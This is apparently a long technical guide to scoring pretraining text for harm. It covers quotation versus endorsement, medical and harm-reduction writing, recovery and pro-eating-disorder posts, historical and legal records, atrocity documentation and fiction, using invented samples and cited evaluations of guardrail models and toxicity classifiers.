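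A writer can also use quotation to disguise endorsement. "Somebody painted 'Velnians are vermin' on the bridge, and I never saw a truer sign" both mentions the slogan and endorses it. The evidence for the prompt fix has a serious gap here. The counter-speech in the test came from people rejecting the claims, so a model that treated every mention as harmless would have made no errors on it. The prompt does limit its exemption to debunking, but both of its examples of mention are rebuttals. A developer who uses the prompt should add an example of an approving quotation, labelled hateful, and test on other approving quotations.

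### When the text is a web page

The pairs contain as many hateful statements as replies, but in FineWeb, by Mendu and colleagues' estimate, only 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence and 3.5% discuss them. If GPT-4's error rates on short texts also held for pages, and it made no other false flags, these would be the results for 100,000 pages:

| Prompt | Pages promoting hate or violence flagged | Pages discussing them flagged | Precision |
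|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 240 of 300 | 311 of 3,500 | 44% |
| With use and mention explained | 233 of 300 | 54 of 3,500 | 81% |

The longer prompt would miss seven more harmful pages and keep 257 more harmless ones. That would be a good trade for most developers, but there are reasons to expect different error rates on pages. Hu and colleagues caution that both filters in their study suit short, prompt-like text. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services did comparatively well on a dataset with longer comments, perhaps because context helps. But those comments averaged only 48 words, about a tenth of an average web page, and the datasets differed in other ways.

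Web pages may also mark a quoted speech with an indent or a coloured box instead of quotation marks. A program that extracts plain text may lose that formatting, so that the speech reads as the author's own words. A page that debunks myths may use each myth as a heading, without quotation marks, and answer it in the paragraphs below. If a scorer processes the headings separately from the answers, its input is a list of hateful claims.

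A developer can test for these problems with pairs of page-length documents. For each page that rebuts a claim, someone writes a second version of the same length, with the same quotations, that accepts the claim. The test set should also include myth lists, approving quotations and abusive replies, and the decisive sentence should be near the top of some pages and near the end of others. With about 450 rebuttal pages, the developer could measure a 5% false positive rate to within two percentage points. With only 90, the margin would be about four and a half points.

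## Scoring medical, sexual-health, recovery and harm-reduction text

A harm scorer may flag health writing because it names body parts, sex acts, drugs and injuries, and often tells readers what to do. It seldom includes a statement like "this was a lie" that would help the scorer, because most of it isn't arguing with anyone. The writer is trying to reduce harm, and usually does so by explaining plainly how it happens.

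| Kind of text | What triggers a flag | What shows its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical text | Anatomy, wounds, poisons, doses, steps of a procedure | Symptoms, diagnosis, side effects, when to see a doctor |
| Sex education | Names of genitals and sex acts, instructions, young readers | Contraception, infection, consent, clinics |
| Safer-use advice | Drug names and slang, amounts, ways of taking a drug, no condemnation | Signs of overdose, drug checking, advice not to use alone |
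| Recovery story | Terms for self-harm or eating disorders, body weights, memories of harmful acts | Treatment, setbacks described as setbacks, where to find help |

The features in the last column are only clues, since a drug seller or a pro-anorexia forum can copy any of them.

### Clinical text

The annotators working with Stranisci and colleagues most often said they would keep a sentence because it contained practical information, a reason they gave for 76 sentences. One of these describes examining a wart by scraping off rough skin to see tiny blood clots. Qwen3Guard wrongly marked it as controversial under "unethical acts".

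Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *RELIANCE*, tested three guardrail models from 2024 on reproductive health. They collected the top six TikTok videos for each of 56 questions about pregnancy and the months after birth. Each guardrail first checked the question together with a video's transcript, and then checked the whole exchange, including a language model's answer.

| Guardrail model | Flagged questions | Flagged answers |
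|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 3.57% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0% | 4.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 0% | 0.5% |

Balloli and colleagues treat these flags as false positives. They warn against comparing the three models, because each enforces different guidelines.

The rates are low, and 3.57% is 2 in 56, so OpenAI's model may have made errors on only two questions. The errors still show how the models classify questions. For example, OpenAI's model flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

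When Llama Guard flagged an answer, it was mostly for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical advice. Balloli and colleagues call its definition vague in this setting. Nearly every answer contained medical information, so consistent use of the category would have flagged nearly all of them, not 4.2%. A developer who reuses Llama Guard on a corpus should ignore this category. Applying it literally would remove most medical writing, and with it much of the trained model's medical knowledge, while relying on Llama Guard's actual flags would remove a small and fairly arbitrary part of that writing.

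Clinical text can also do harm by being wrong, which a scorer can't detect from its vocabulary or stance. The clinicians in the study judged about 30% of 409 health claims from the videos inaccurate and 16% harmful. One harmful claim promoted a "fertility cocktail", which a scorer looking for violence, drugs or sex would miss.

Language models varied in how well they found such claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether a whole video was harmful 86% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 69%. A third of the videos were harmful, so always answering "harmless" would have been right about 67% of the time. Developers who want to remove false medical advice need a separate accuracy label, and a cheap model may not be able to assign it reliably.

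### Sex education

The best early evidence on sexual-health text comes from web filters in American schools and libraries. Richardson and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal JAMA, tested commonly used filters on health sites and pornography found through web searches. These are the average blocking rates:

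| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Moving the filters from the least to the most restrictive setting blocked four more pornographic sites and about 23 more health sites out of every hundred of each. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary from the foundation that commissioned the study, concludes that filters can block pornography without blocking much health information if they aren't set too high.

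At the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked few health sites on average, but they blocked about one in ten of those found with some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms" and "safe sex". The Advocate (2002) reported that the blocked sites included two from federal health agencies, one about sexually transmitted diseases and the other about birth control. Blocks at this setting were errors because it targeted only pornography. Higher settings covered more subjects, so a library that chose a higher setting may have blocked some of these sites on purpose.

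The filters are long obsolete, but the trade-off applies to any scorer whose remaining misses are hard to find. Before lowering the threshold to catch the last few pornographic pages, a developer should count how many sex-education pages the change would also catch.

A written definition can help by listing what to keep. The content policy in *X-Guard* (2025), a paper on a multilingual guardrail, expressly allows sex education, general information about sexual activities and guidance on sexual health. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further in one respect by excluding text-only content from its category of pornographic content harmful to children.

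Stance is hard to score in sexual-health text because sex is not itself a harm, and a lesson on condoms may well be "for" sex. The developer has to name the harm first. If the harm is coercion or abuse, stance works as it does for hatred. If the developer only wants to keep explicit material out of the corpus, it is more useful to score whether the text mainly informs or mainly tries to arouse.

### Safer-use advice for people who take drugs

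Harm reduction, in drug policy, means making drug use less dangerous for people who will take drugs anyway. A typical leaflet might tell readers to have a drug tested, start with a small amount and stay with someone who knows the signs of an overdose. It gives instructions about an illegal drug and doesn't tell anyone to stop, so a scorer can easily mistake it for promotion of drug use.

*Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* (Gomes and Sultan, 2024) describes platforms making this mistake. In 2018 Facebook deleted Sesh Safety, a 50,000-member group that mostly shared safety advice and whose moderators removed attempts to buy or sell drugs. Platforms also deleted posts by The Loop, a British organisation legally accredited to test drugs. When the charity Release added the word "drugs" to the title of its Instagram account, Instagram reviewed the whole account and required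 edits to three older posts before it would recommend the account to other users.

These are individual cases, and one of the two authors is affiliated with Release. The article doesn't estimate how much safety advice platforms remove. It cites research showing that people commonly sell drugs on the same platforms, but it doesn't measure how much of that marketing stays up. Stranisci and colleagues cite the article for the stronger claim that platforms keep drug marketing while removing harm-reduction speech.

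Their own audit has a clearer example of marketing that all four pretraining filters passed, an advertisement for cannabis gummies that consisted mostly of product names and the words "for sale". Two of the three guardrail models labelled it unsafe, and Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial. A scorer trained on alarming vocabulary will tend to rate a safety leaflet as more harmful than an advertisement like this, because the leaflet can hardly avoid words for injury, overdose or death and the advertisement can leave them out.

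Part of the problem is how the rules define approval. Meta's rules, as Gomes and Sultan quote them, disallow content that admits to personal drug use without acknowledging help to stop. By that standard, only recovery stories and warnings have an acceptable stance. It would be better to define approval by the text's stance towards the harm, such as overdose or infection. The leaflet is written to prevent overdose and is neutral about drug use, whereas the advertisement promotes drug use and doesn't mention overdose.

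Usable detail also needs a narrower definition here. The amount that makes a dose dangerous would ordinarily count as usable detail, but it is also the most protective fact in the leaflet. According to Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, but for harmful substances it covers only content that encourages a person to take them. A developer could draw the same distinction by flagging drug text for encouragement or sale but not for explaining how to take a drug more safely. Instructions for making a drug would need a separate rule.

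Platforms may also affect the corpus before any scorer runs, because advice they delete can't appear in a later crawl. Gomes and Sultan report that some writers switch to coded language to avoid deletion, which makes their advice harder to understand. A scorer that removed half of the remaining advice might therefore do more damage than its error rate suggests.

### Recovery stories and pro-anorexia forums

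People recovering from self-harm or an eating disorder often describe what they did and how it felt in the same words as people who are still doing it. Some labels don't separate the two groups. In the test set that Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024) built for *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, the self-harm class covers anything that "relates to" self-harm, suicide or suicidal thoughts. "Safe" is a separate class, so a recovery story doesn't clearly count as safe. On Yin and colleagues' severity scale, educational resources and first-aid tips are at the harmless end, but accounts of real experience are a step higher even when they aren't graphic.

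These schemes are too broad, but flagging some recovery writing is reasonable. Ofcom points out that people who are unwell and have little expertise may share harmful content as part of a recovery story without intending harm. Harmless posts can also attract comments that explain methods. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of recovery content on TikTok, reviews research in which "transformation" videos often looked like weight-loss inspiration before turning to recovery.

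The opposite problem is a harmful community that sounds supportive. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, describe pro-anorexia communities as places where people find empathy and a sense of belonging, and also where they look for "buddies" to go through periods of food restriction with. Here is an invented message:

"Proud of you for holding out today. Message me tonight if you feel like giving in."

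A supportive message urging someone not to give in can oppose harm or endorse it, depending on where it was posted. In a group for people who have stopped drinking, it encourages the reader not to drink, but on a pro-anorexia forum, it encourages the reader not to eat. A scorer that can't tell which forum the message came from should label the stance "unclear".

A forum's name may not show whether its posts support recovery or endorse harm. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 97 questions from a site called ED Support Forum, which it describes both as offering support to people with eating disorders and as a pro-anorexia community. A typical question, as the paper paraphrases it, begins "So close to my UGW" and asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month. Only the abbreviation, which stands for "ultimate goal weight", distinguishes it from a question that could appear on any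 diet site.

Wang and colleagues used the questions to test chatbots and graded the answers by their likely effect on a vulnerable reader, ignoring tone, stated intent and disclaimers. Applied to training documents, this standard would also stop a supportive tone from excusing harmful advice. But it would flag a lot of ordinary writing about diet and exercise, because almost any of it could harm somebody who is already ill. The standard suits chatbots better than a corpus, because a chatbot may know something about the person asking, while a document in a corpus has no particular reader.

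A language model judge applied the standard more leniently than a clinician did. On 628 ratings, the two agreed 74% of the time, and the judge gave the lower risk rating in 18% of cases and the higher in 7%. Some of the gap may exist because the judge saw the original question and the clinician saw only the answer. It could also reflect the clinician's own standards, since only one took part. A developer who labels eating-disorder text with a model should still check the pages it passes as well as those it flags.

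In *Tied In on TikTok*, Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried a label closer to stance. They used Google's Gemini to sort eating-disorder videos into four classes based on each video, its caption and its transcript, then checked the results against two sets of 200 hand-labelled videos.

| Class | Precision, first set | Recall, first set | Precision, second set | Recall, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
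| Pro-eating-disorder | 93% | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Experiences | 74% | 63% | 94% | 78% |
| Recovery | 49% | 78% | 80% | 96% |
| Social support | 50% | 15% | 75% | 38% |

In the first set, about half of the videos that Gemini labelled as recovery belonged to another class. In the second set, a third of the videos it labelled as pro-eating-disorder belonged to another class. Its perfect recall for pro-eating-disorder videos in the second set is probably based on very few videos. About 3% of the labelled videos in the full collection were pro-eating-disorder, so a set of 200 would contain about six at that rate. The support class was so hard to recognise that Bickham and colleagues left it out of their later analysis.

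The definitions may have caused some of the errors. The prompt lists calorie counting, dieting and "food guilt" as themes of pro-eating-disorder content, but someone who hates their eating disorder can also write about feeling guilty after a meal. The model also had to choose one class, so it couldn't record that a video both described recovery and gave weight-loss tips. Separate fields for stance and usable detail would let it record both.

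### Suicide-reporting guidelines as a model

Guidelines for journalists who report on suicide already separate these questions. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a systematic review, lists 14 recommendations. On detail, reporters should not describe the method, give details of the place or report what a suicide note contained. On stance, they should not romanticise or normalise suicide or present it as a solution to problems. They should also include something positive, such as accurate information about where to get help or stories about how people coped.

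An article about suicide can leave out the method and place, as reporting guidelines advise, and still use stigmatising or glorifying language. *News Media Framing of Suicide Circumstances and Gender* found that such language persisted in news reports whether or not they followed the guidelines. A scorer that checked only for methods and places would miss it.

Language models can apply such a checklist fairly well. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* compared two models with two human reviewers on 40 articles. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation in which 1 is perfect, was 0.81 to 0.87 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.73 to 0.78 for Claude Opus. Claude Opus tended to rate the articles as less compliant. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) reported agreement of 0.77 on 120 articles in English, Hebrew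 and French. These results are encouraging for news, but professional articles are easier to read than forum posts full of abbreviations. Agreement on overall compliance also doesn't show that a model can judge stance.

Developers should copy the structure of the journalists' guidelines but set their own limits. The guidelines forbid describing a method because vulnerable readers may imitate it, whereas the concern with a training corpus is that a model may learn to give instructions. A report that names a method in one word breaks the journalists' rule but gives a model almost nothing it could turn into instructions.

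### Two posts made of the same words

These invented posts contain the same fifteen words in a different order, and neither describes a method.

| | Recovery post | Romanticising post |
|---|---|---|
| Text | I used to think my scars were beautiful. Now I know self-harm was an illness. | I used to think self-harm was an illness. Now I know my scars were beautiful. |
| Subject | Self-harm | Self-harm |
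| Speaker | Author | Author |
| Stance | Against | For |
| Usable detail | None | None |

Any scorer that ignores word order gives both posts the same score. Adding word pairs helps little, because both posts contain the full phrases "my scars were beautiful" and "self-harm was an illness". The scorer has to treat "used to think" as introducing a belief the author has given up and "now I know" as introducing the one that replaced it.

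The romanticising post and the recovery post differ only in stance, so a rule that flags self-harm text when its stance is "for" removes the first and keeps the second. But that rule would also keep a recovery story that explained exactly how the author hurt themselves and hid it. For self-harm, a developer should therefore flag text if its stance is "for" or if it gives enough detail to act on. The developer would then flag the detailed recovery story while still recording its stance as "against", and if they can cut passages, they could remove the method and keep the rest.

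## Scoring news, historical records and documentation of atrocities

Reporters, courts and archivists often reproduce hateful statements and accounts of violence without arguing against them, so a scorer can't rely on a nearby rebuttal to tell documentation from endorsement.

### News reports mistaken for endorsement

Mendu and colleagues found this problem in both of their own tools. They define a reporting page as one that only reports an incident of hate, violence or other harm, without trying to justify or promote it. Such a page should be Topical, but the tools often confused it with Toxic pages. These are their results for pages that promote hate or violence:

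| Tool | Source of the test labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, run on GPT-4o | Two human experts | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HarmFormer | The prompt | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The experts had labelled 43 pages Toxic for hate and violence, so the prompt found about 26 of them, missed about 17 and wrongly flagged about ten others. Mendu and colleagues attribute both the low precision and the low recall to reporting pages. Flagging harmless reports explains the low precision well, but it can't lower recall. The missed pages did promote hate or violence, and the prompt perhaps missed them because some read like news.

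HarmFormer learned the confusion from the prompt used to label all its training pages. If the prompt labels one report of a hate crime Toxic and a similar one Topical, the classifier trains on contradictory examples. Its predictions for such reports in general become uncertain, and small differences in wording determine which ones it flags.

Most of HarmFormer's false positives were reporting pages, but its test can't show how often the model was really wrong, because the test labels also came from the prompt. Labelling more pages with the prompt would repeat the problem. A developer would do better to have people label a few hundred reporting pages, then use some for training and the rest for testing.

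The prompt probably makes this mistake less often on ordinary web pages than in the test. If all ten of its false flags in the test were on the 59 pages that discuss hate or violence, it mislabelled about one in six of them. In FineWeb, it would have mislabelled only about one in 13 such pages, even if every page it labelled Toxic for hate and violence were really a report.

### Old crime reports, scripture and bad scans

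Historical text causes further errors. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, tried an existing classifier on Common Corpus, a public-domain collection with many books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. The classifier had learned from modern English comments, including Civil Comments, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic*. It gave these texts almost the highest possible toxicity:

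| Text | Score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| An account of a drunken man who cuts his mother's throat | 0.99 | Violent words |
| A Bible passage about forbidden meat and tithes | 0.99 | Archaic language |
| A French page about inscriptions on church bells, garbled by scanning | 0.97 | Capital letters and broken characters |

Arnett and colleagues picked these examples from the highest-scoring texts, so the examples show how the classifier fails but not how often. The causes are also guesses, since nobody rescored the Bible passage in modern English or the French page after correcting it. A word list would make mistakes on this material too, since in one set of old newspapers "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

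### How Celadon learned its labels

Arnett and colleagues built a replacement called Celadon. It scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence and abuse. As defined, the scale measures a passage's stance rather than its subject, so a passage that mentions stereotypes or violence objectively gets 0. Implied bias gets 1, clearly expressed bias gets 2, and promoting hatred or calling for violence gets 3.

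To produce the labels, people first scored 15 passages, ignoring slurs so that particular words wouldn't decide the result. The team adjusted a prompt until Llama 3.1 8B gave similar scores, then used it to label two million passages from 13 collections. They trained Celadon, an encoder with about 140 million parameters and a separate output for each dimension, on about 640,000 of these passages, about half of which had no toxicity. Celadon scores 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes 3.4 hours on the same processor.

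Fifteen passages is a very small sample, and the published explanations suggest that the annotators sometimes scored the subject matter rather than how the passage treated it. One passage complains that white Southerners live idly off Black labour. The annotators say that it describes the system objectively and criticises it, yet they give it 2 for racial bias. Another passage is testimony about a child found lying in a yard. The annotators say that it is neither toxic nor offensive and doesn't promote violence, but they give it 1 for violence. Based on their own explanations, both passages should score 0 on the written scale.

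Llama had a similar weakness. Arnett and colleagues report that it was very sensitive to any description of a violent event. About 36% of the training passages scored above 0 for violence, or roughly 70% of the passages with any toxicity. Celadon gave the same violence score as Llama for 80% of held-out passages, but that 80% includes passages Llama scored wrongly.

Adding the scores together makes it hard for sincere hatred to count as seriously toxic. The team treats a total of 7 or more across the five dimensions as toxic, so a passage must score on at least three of them. A calm essay in favour of racial segregation could score 3 for race and 0 for everything else, which would make it only mildly toxic and earn it a content warning. A lurid account of a religious riot could score 3 for violence and 2 each for race and religion, for a total of 7. The team set lenient thresholds to preserve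 historical text, but a developer looking for endorsement should use the highest single score among the four kinds of bias rather than the total.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe using Celadon to filter the public-domain text before releasing the full collection of about two trillion tokens. The collection's cultural section, which holds the old books and newspapers, has 886 billion of those tokens. They warn that Celadon may not work on web text without adaptation. A developer whose corpus contains both kinds of text should test a scorer on each separately.

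Their tool for estimating scan quality checks whether short runs of words are recognisable as the document's language, without needing a corrected copy for comparison. A developer could use it to find badly scanned pages, then repair those pages before trusting their harm scores.

### Unfamiliar language and sincere prejudice

A scorer is wrong to flag the Bible passage for its archaic wording. But many old texts also express sincere prejudice, and a scorer is right to flag those. The same scorer can flag harmless texts and miss prejudiced ones, because unfamiliar language can be mistaken for prejudice and can also make real prejudice harder to recognize.

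*Pile of Law* (2022), which presents a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text, gives an example from the US Supreme Court. The researchers ran four toxicity classifiers on quotations from three rulings:

| Ruling | What the quotation does | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | Denies citizenship to descendants of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
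| *Loving* (1967) | Describes a ban on interracial marriage that the court struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter* (1969) | Asserts that only minorities need shielding from unequal treatment | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

All four classifiers score *Loving* above *Dred Scott*, so no threshold on any of them would remove the racist ruling and keep the one that overturned a racist law. Three quotations only illustrate the problem, but the wider results are consistent with it. In civil rights cases, the share of sentences flagged as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the courts were dismantling legal segregation and probably quoted many of the laws they struck down. Profanity-check and Perspective also agreed less on older rulings.

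Special settings for legal text may not solve this. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a filter that accepts text with a Detoxify score below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5 and can send the rest to a language model. For legal, clinical and social-science text, it recommends raising the lower limit to 0.2. With the Detoxify scores in the table, the filter would still reject *Loving*, which scores above 0.5, and could send *Dred Scott* to the language model. The toolkit's default version of Detoxify may give different scores.

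Giving a classifier more context doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. When the *Pile of Law* team added two sentences on each side of the sentences that ToxiGen had rated most toxic, the scores fell by about 0.56 on a scale of 0 to 1. Some of those sentences may have been quotations that deserved a lower score in context, but the scores also fell for plainly toxic sentences.

Recent language models also struggle with old text. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's labels for emotion and irony with human labels on paragraphs from 17th-century English books. The model sometimes misread the author's standpoint. In a separate experiment, a strong classifier became steadily less accurate as a language model rewrote text in more archaic styles. Developers could run the same test on a harm scorer by rewriting modern texts whose correct labels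 they already know, though real historical text is probably harder to score than these rewrites.

Models also misjudge historical text when the meanings of words have changed. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary over time, notes that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been derogatory. A prompt for historical text should therefore give the date, if known, and ask what attitude the passage conveyed when it was written.

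After a scorer correctly identifies sincere prejudice in a text, whether to keep the text depends on the model's purpose. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, one model continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The paper argues that suppressing such output would make the models less useful for historical research. That is a good reason to keep prejudiced text when training a historical model, but a much weaker one when training a general assistant. Even for historical models, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes plans for safety warnings and guardrails in future public releases.

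### Documents that endorse the crimes they prove

Propaganda and perpetrators' boasts can be valuable evidence because they endorse harm. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) gives the example of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The International Criminal Court issued warrants for his arrest based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his unit had posted. Lawyers for Gambia likewise used Facebook posts by Myanmar officials as evidence of genocidal intent.

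An archive's reasons for keeping such a post don't change what its author meant. Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should remove incitement from public view, but wants them to preserve copies for investigators. Developers can similarly exclude the post from training and keep it in a separate store for historians or for testing scorers.

*Pile of Law* points out that slurs in modern court records are more likely to be quotations, because professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers to use openly biased language. This makes those records easier to score, but it does not help with older rulings such as *Dred Scott*, speeches by legislators, or stereotypes expressed in polite words.

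Testimony often combines graphic detail with the perpetrators' words. A survivor may have to repeat a guard's insults to explain what happened. The scorer should attribute those insults to the guard and judge the survivor's stance from the rest of the account.

### The removal of Syrian war footage

Automated tools that screen for objectionable content can also remove documentation of atrocities. In 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find objectionable videos. The New Arab, citing the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence from the war, reported that about 180 channels connected with Syria closed in the following months. The group worked with YouTube to recover about 20 channels and 400,000 videos. By 2021, the group had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to Rudaw.

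Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing in 2019 for the Syrian Archive and two other rights groups, counted at least 206,077 videos of rights violations that had become unavailable on YouTube, including 381 that showed airstrikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's collection, or 21%, were no longer online. But some users had deleted their own videos or made them private, so the 21% isn't an error rate. The restored videos are better evidence of mistakes, because YouTube reversed its own decisions.

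Facebook's figures for the first three months of 2020 suggest that appeals catch only some mistaken removals. When users appealed, the company restored 25% of posts removed for graphic violence and 13% of those removed as terrorist propaganda. It also restored 199,200 pieces of supposed terrorist propaganda without an appeal, almost nine times as many as it restored after appeals.

These numbers don't transfer to text corpora, because most of the Syrian evidence concerns video, and a platform may deliberately ban graphic footage even when it documents a crime. The causes of the errors are more relevant. A scorer that reacts to violence will flag a victim's record along with a perpetrator's boast. Closing a channel removes everything on it, and a block list of web addresses can likewise remove a whole archive of testimony.

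Filtering a page out of a corpus does less damage in one way than taking it offline, because the original stays available and courts can still use it. But the people who wrote the removed pages don't find out and can't appeal, so the developer has to look for mistakes. The model also loses most where there is little other documentation. Removing one account of a famous massacre will hardly affect what the model learns, but removing one of three accounts of a village's destruction might affect it noticeably.

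### Labelling quotations and reproduced sources

Annotators can use these rules to fill in the speaker and stance fields:

1. If the text attributes harmful words to someone else, name that person or document as the speaker and judge the stance of the surrounding text. A report that attributes the words and takes no side is neutral.
2. If a page reproduces a source without comment, look for a title, date, case number or archive note that presents it as a record. If there is one, treat the source as quoted and the page as neutral.
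3. If nothing presents the source as a record, treat its author as the speaker and record the source's own stance.

Usable detail still gets its own label, even in a court exhibit.

| Invented document | Speaker | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling that quotes a ban on Velnians owning land and strikes it down | Quoted law | Against |
| An 1890 ruling that defends the ban because Velnians are "unfit" to own land | Author | For |
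| A survivor's testimony that repeats the guards' insults | Quoted guards | Against |
| A soldier's boast about burning a Velnian village, with an archive's date and case number | Quoted soldier | Neutral |
| The same boast with nothing around it | Author | For |

The last two rows differ because a model learns only from the text it receives. *Pile of Law* warns that if an offensive quotation fills most of the text a model can read at once, the model will learn from it as if it were direct use. The warning was about models that could read 512 tokens, but a long manifesto with a one-line archive note raises the same problem today. The note should therefore appear in the same training sample as the text it describes. If it doesn't, the sample should be scored by the manifesto's stance.

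These rules can still be too lenient. A propagandist could add an archive note with a false case number, so annotators should ignore the note if the rest of the page promotes the source. A website could also publish accurate, neutral reports of crimes by Velnians and never mention crimes by anyone else. Each page would pass, so a developer would have to compare many pages from the site to see its stance.

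## Judging fiction, creative writing and role-play

In testimony and court records, an annotator can name the speaker and judge the stance of the surrounding text. In a novel, the surrounding text belongs to a narrator, who may be a fool or the villain. The author may condemn a cruel speech 20 chapters later, or leave the reader to judge it.

Scores for individual sentences don't account for whether a character or the author is speaking. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports high levels of toxicity in 100,000 random sentences from the books used to train GPT-1, an early OpenAI model. The toxicity classifier, Perspective, scored each sentence without its surrounding text, so the scores can't distinguish a villain's threat from an author's.

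### Character, narrator and work

A story can express three stances toward the same harm: a character's, the narrator's and the work's. The work's stance is the attitude an attentive reader would think the whole story conveys. The critic Wayne Booth distinguished the narrator from the work in 1961. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition, which calls a narrator reliable when he speaks or acts in line with the work's norms and unreliable when he doesn't.

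All three stances are present in this invented passage:

"The governor said at dinner that Velnians were vermin, and that the winter would see to them. I thought it very well put. Walking home, I passed eleven of their children asleep against the granary door. They were still asleep on Thursday, under the snow, and I remarked to my wife how little they fidget."

| Level | Stance towards the governor's claim | Evidence |
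|---|---|---|
| Character (the governor) | For | He calls Velnians vermin and looks forward to their deaths |
| Narrator | For | He admires the remark and sees nothing wrong at the granary |
| Work | Against, by implication | The reader realises that the children have frozen to death |

A scorer that names the governor as the speaker and then judges the text around his words will wrongly record the narrator's stance. For fiction, the stance field should hold the work's stance, with a separate entry for any narrator who has opinions. The severity rubric that Yin and colleagues wrote for chatbot answers records neither, because none of its seven dimensions covers who is speaking. A story can also contain usable detail, whatever its characters, narrator or author think of it.

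### When the moral lies outside the excerpt

The label for the granary passage depends on how much of the novel the scorer reads.

| What the scorer reads | Stance it is likely to assign | Stance of the work |
|---|---|---|
| The first two sentences | For | Against |
| The whole passage | Against | Against |
| The whole passage, from a novel whose last chapter reveals that the children were shamming and let raiders into the town | Against | For |

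In the last row, the passage seems to mock the governor, but the plot proves him right. A scorer that read only the passage would miss the endorsement.

The last chapter will usually be in a different training sample from the passage. A developer therefore needs two labels, one for the stance visible in each sample and one for the stance of the whole work. If a sample is plainly fiction but gives no clue to the work's stance, the sample's label should be "unclear".

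Models can miss clues that a narrator is unreliable, even when an excerpt contains enough of them. Brei and colleagues collected 817 first-person texts, about 500 of them short excerpts from fiction, and had people with degrees in English literature label three kinds of unreliability. The first is verbal, such as "it's hard to remember". The second is contradiction, usually by a different character. The third is resemblance to a stock type, such as the naïf who is blind to wrongs, which would fit the narrator at the granary.

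The best F1 among six language models, averaged over the possible labels, was 0.64 for verbal signs, 0.36 for contradictions and 0.31 for stock types. The annotators read the same short texts and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect), so missing context can't explain most of the failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

How a story is told can also change a model's verdict on the same events. In one dilemma from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which has made her anxious before. Retelling the story without changing the facts reversed 26 verdicts, and 24 of those reversals went against the man. A harm scorer may have the same weakness, and a developer can check by rewriting a first-person passage in the third person and scoring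 both versions.

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) includes a prompt that could help find the risky passages. A model given this prompt scores, from 1 to 5, how far a text presents events through one character's or narrator's perceptions, thoughts and feelings. The granary passage would score high. A developer could send only high-scoring passages for a longer reading.

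### Reading the whole story

Reading more of a work doesn't guarantee the right answer. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) tested nine models on the complete subtitles of 1,012 films, about 40,000 to 45,000 tokens each. The models described each film, and another model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 against reference answers. The best average scores were 4.16 for the premise of the plot, 3.40 for a full synopsis and 3.11 for the film's moral, social or emotional message.

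Of these, the message is closest to the work's stance, and it had the lowest score. The test may account for part of that low score, since subtitles don't name the speakers and a film can have more than one reasonable moral.

About 80% of the synopses left out a major event and 71% invented one. A developer might save compute by summarising a novel and scoring the summary, but the summary could easily leave out the chapter in which the killer regrets what he did.

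Some stories have no single moral. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) points out that readers may draw different lessons from the same narrative, depending on their culture and values. "Unclear" is the right label for such a story, even after a careful reading of the whole work.

### What tests on stories measure

In most tests on fiction, scorers judge whether a story suits a certain reader, not whether it endorses harm. These judgments can differ, since a war novel can be unsuitable for a child even though it is firmly against war.

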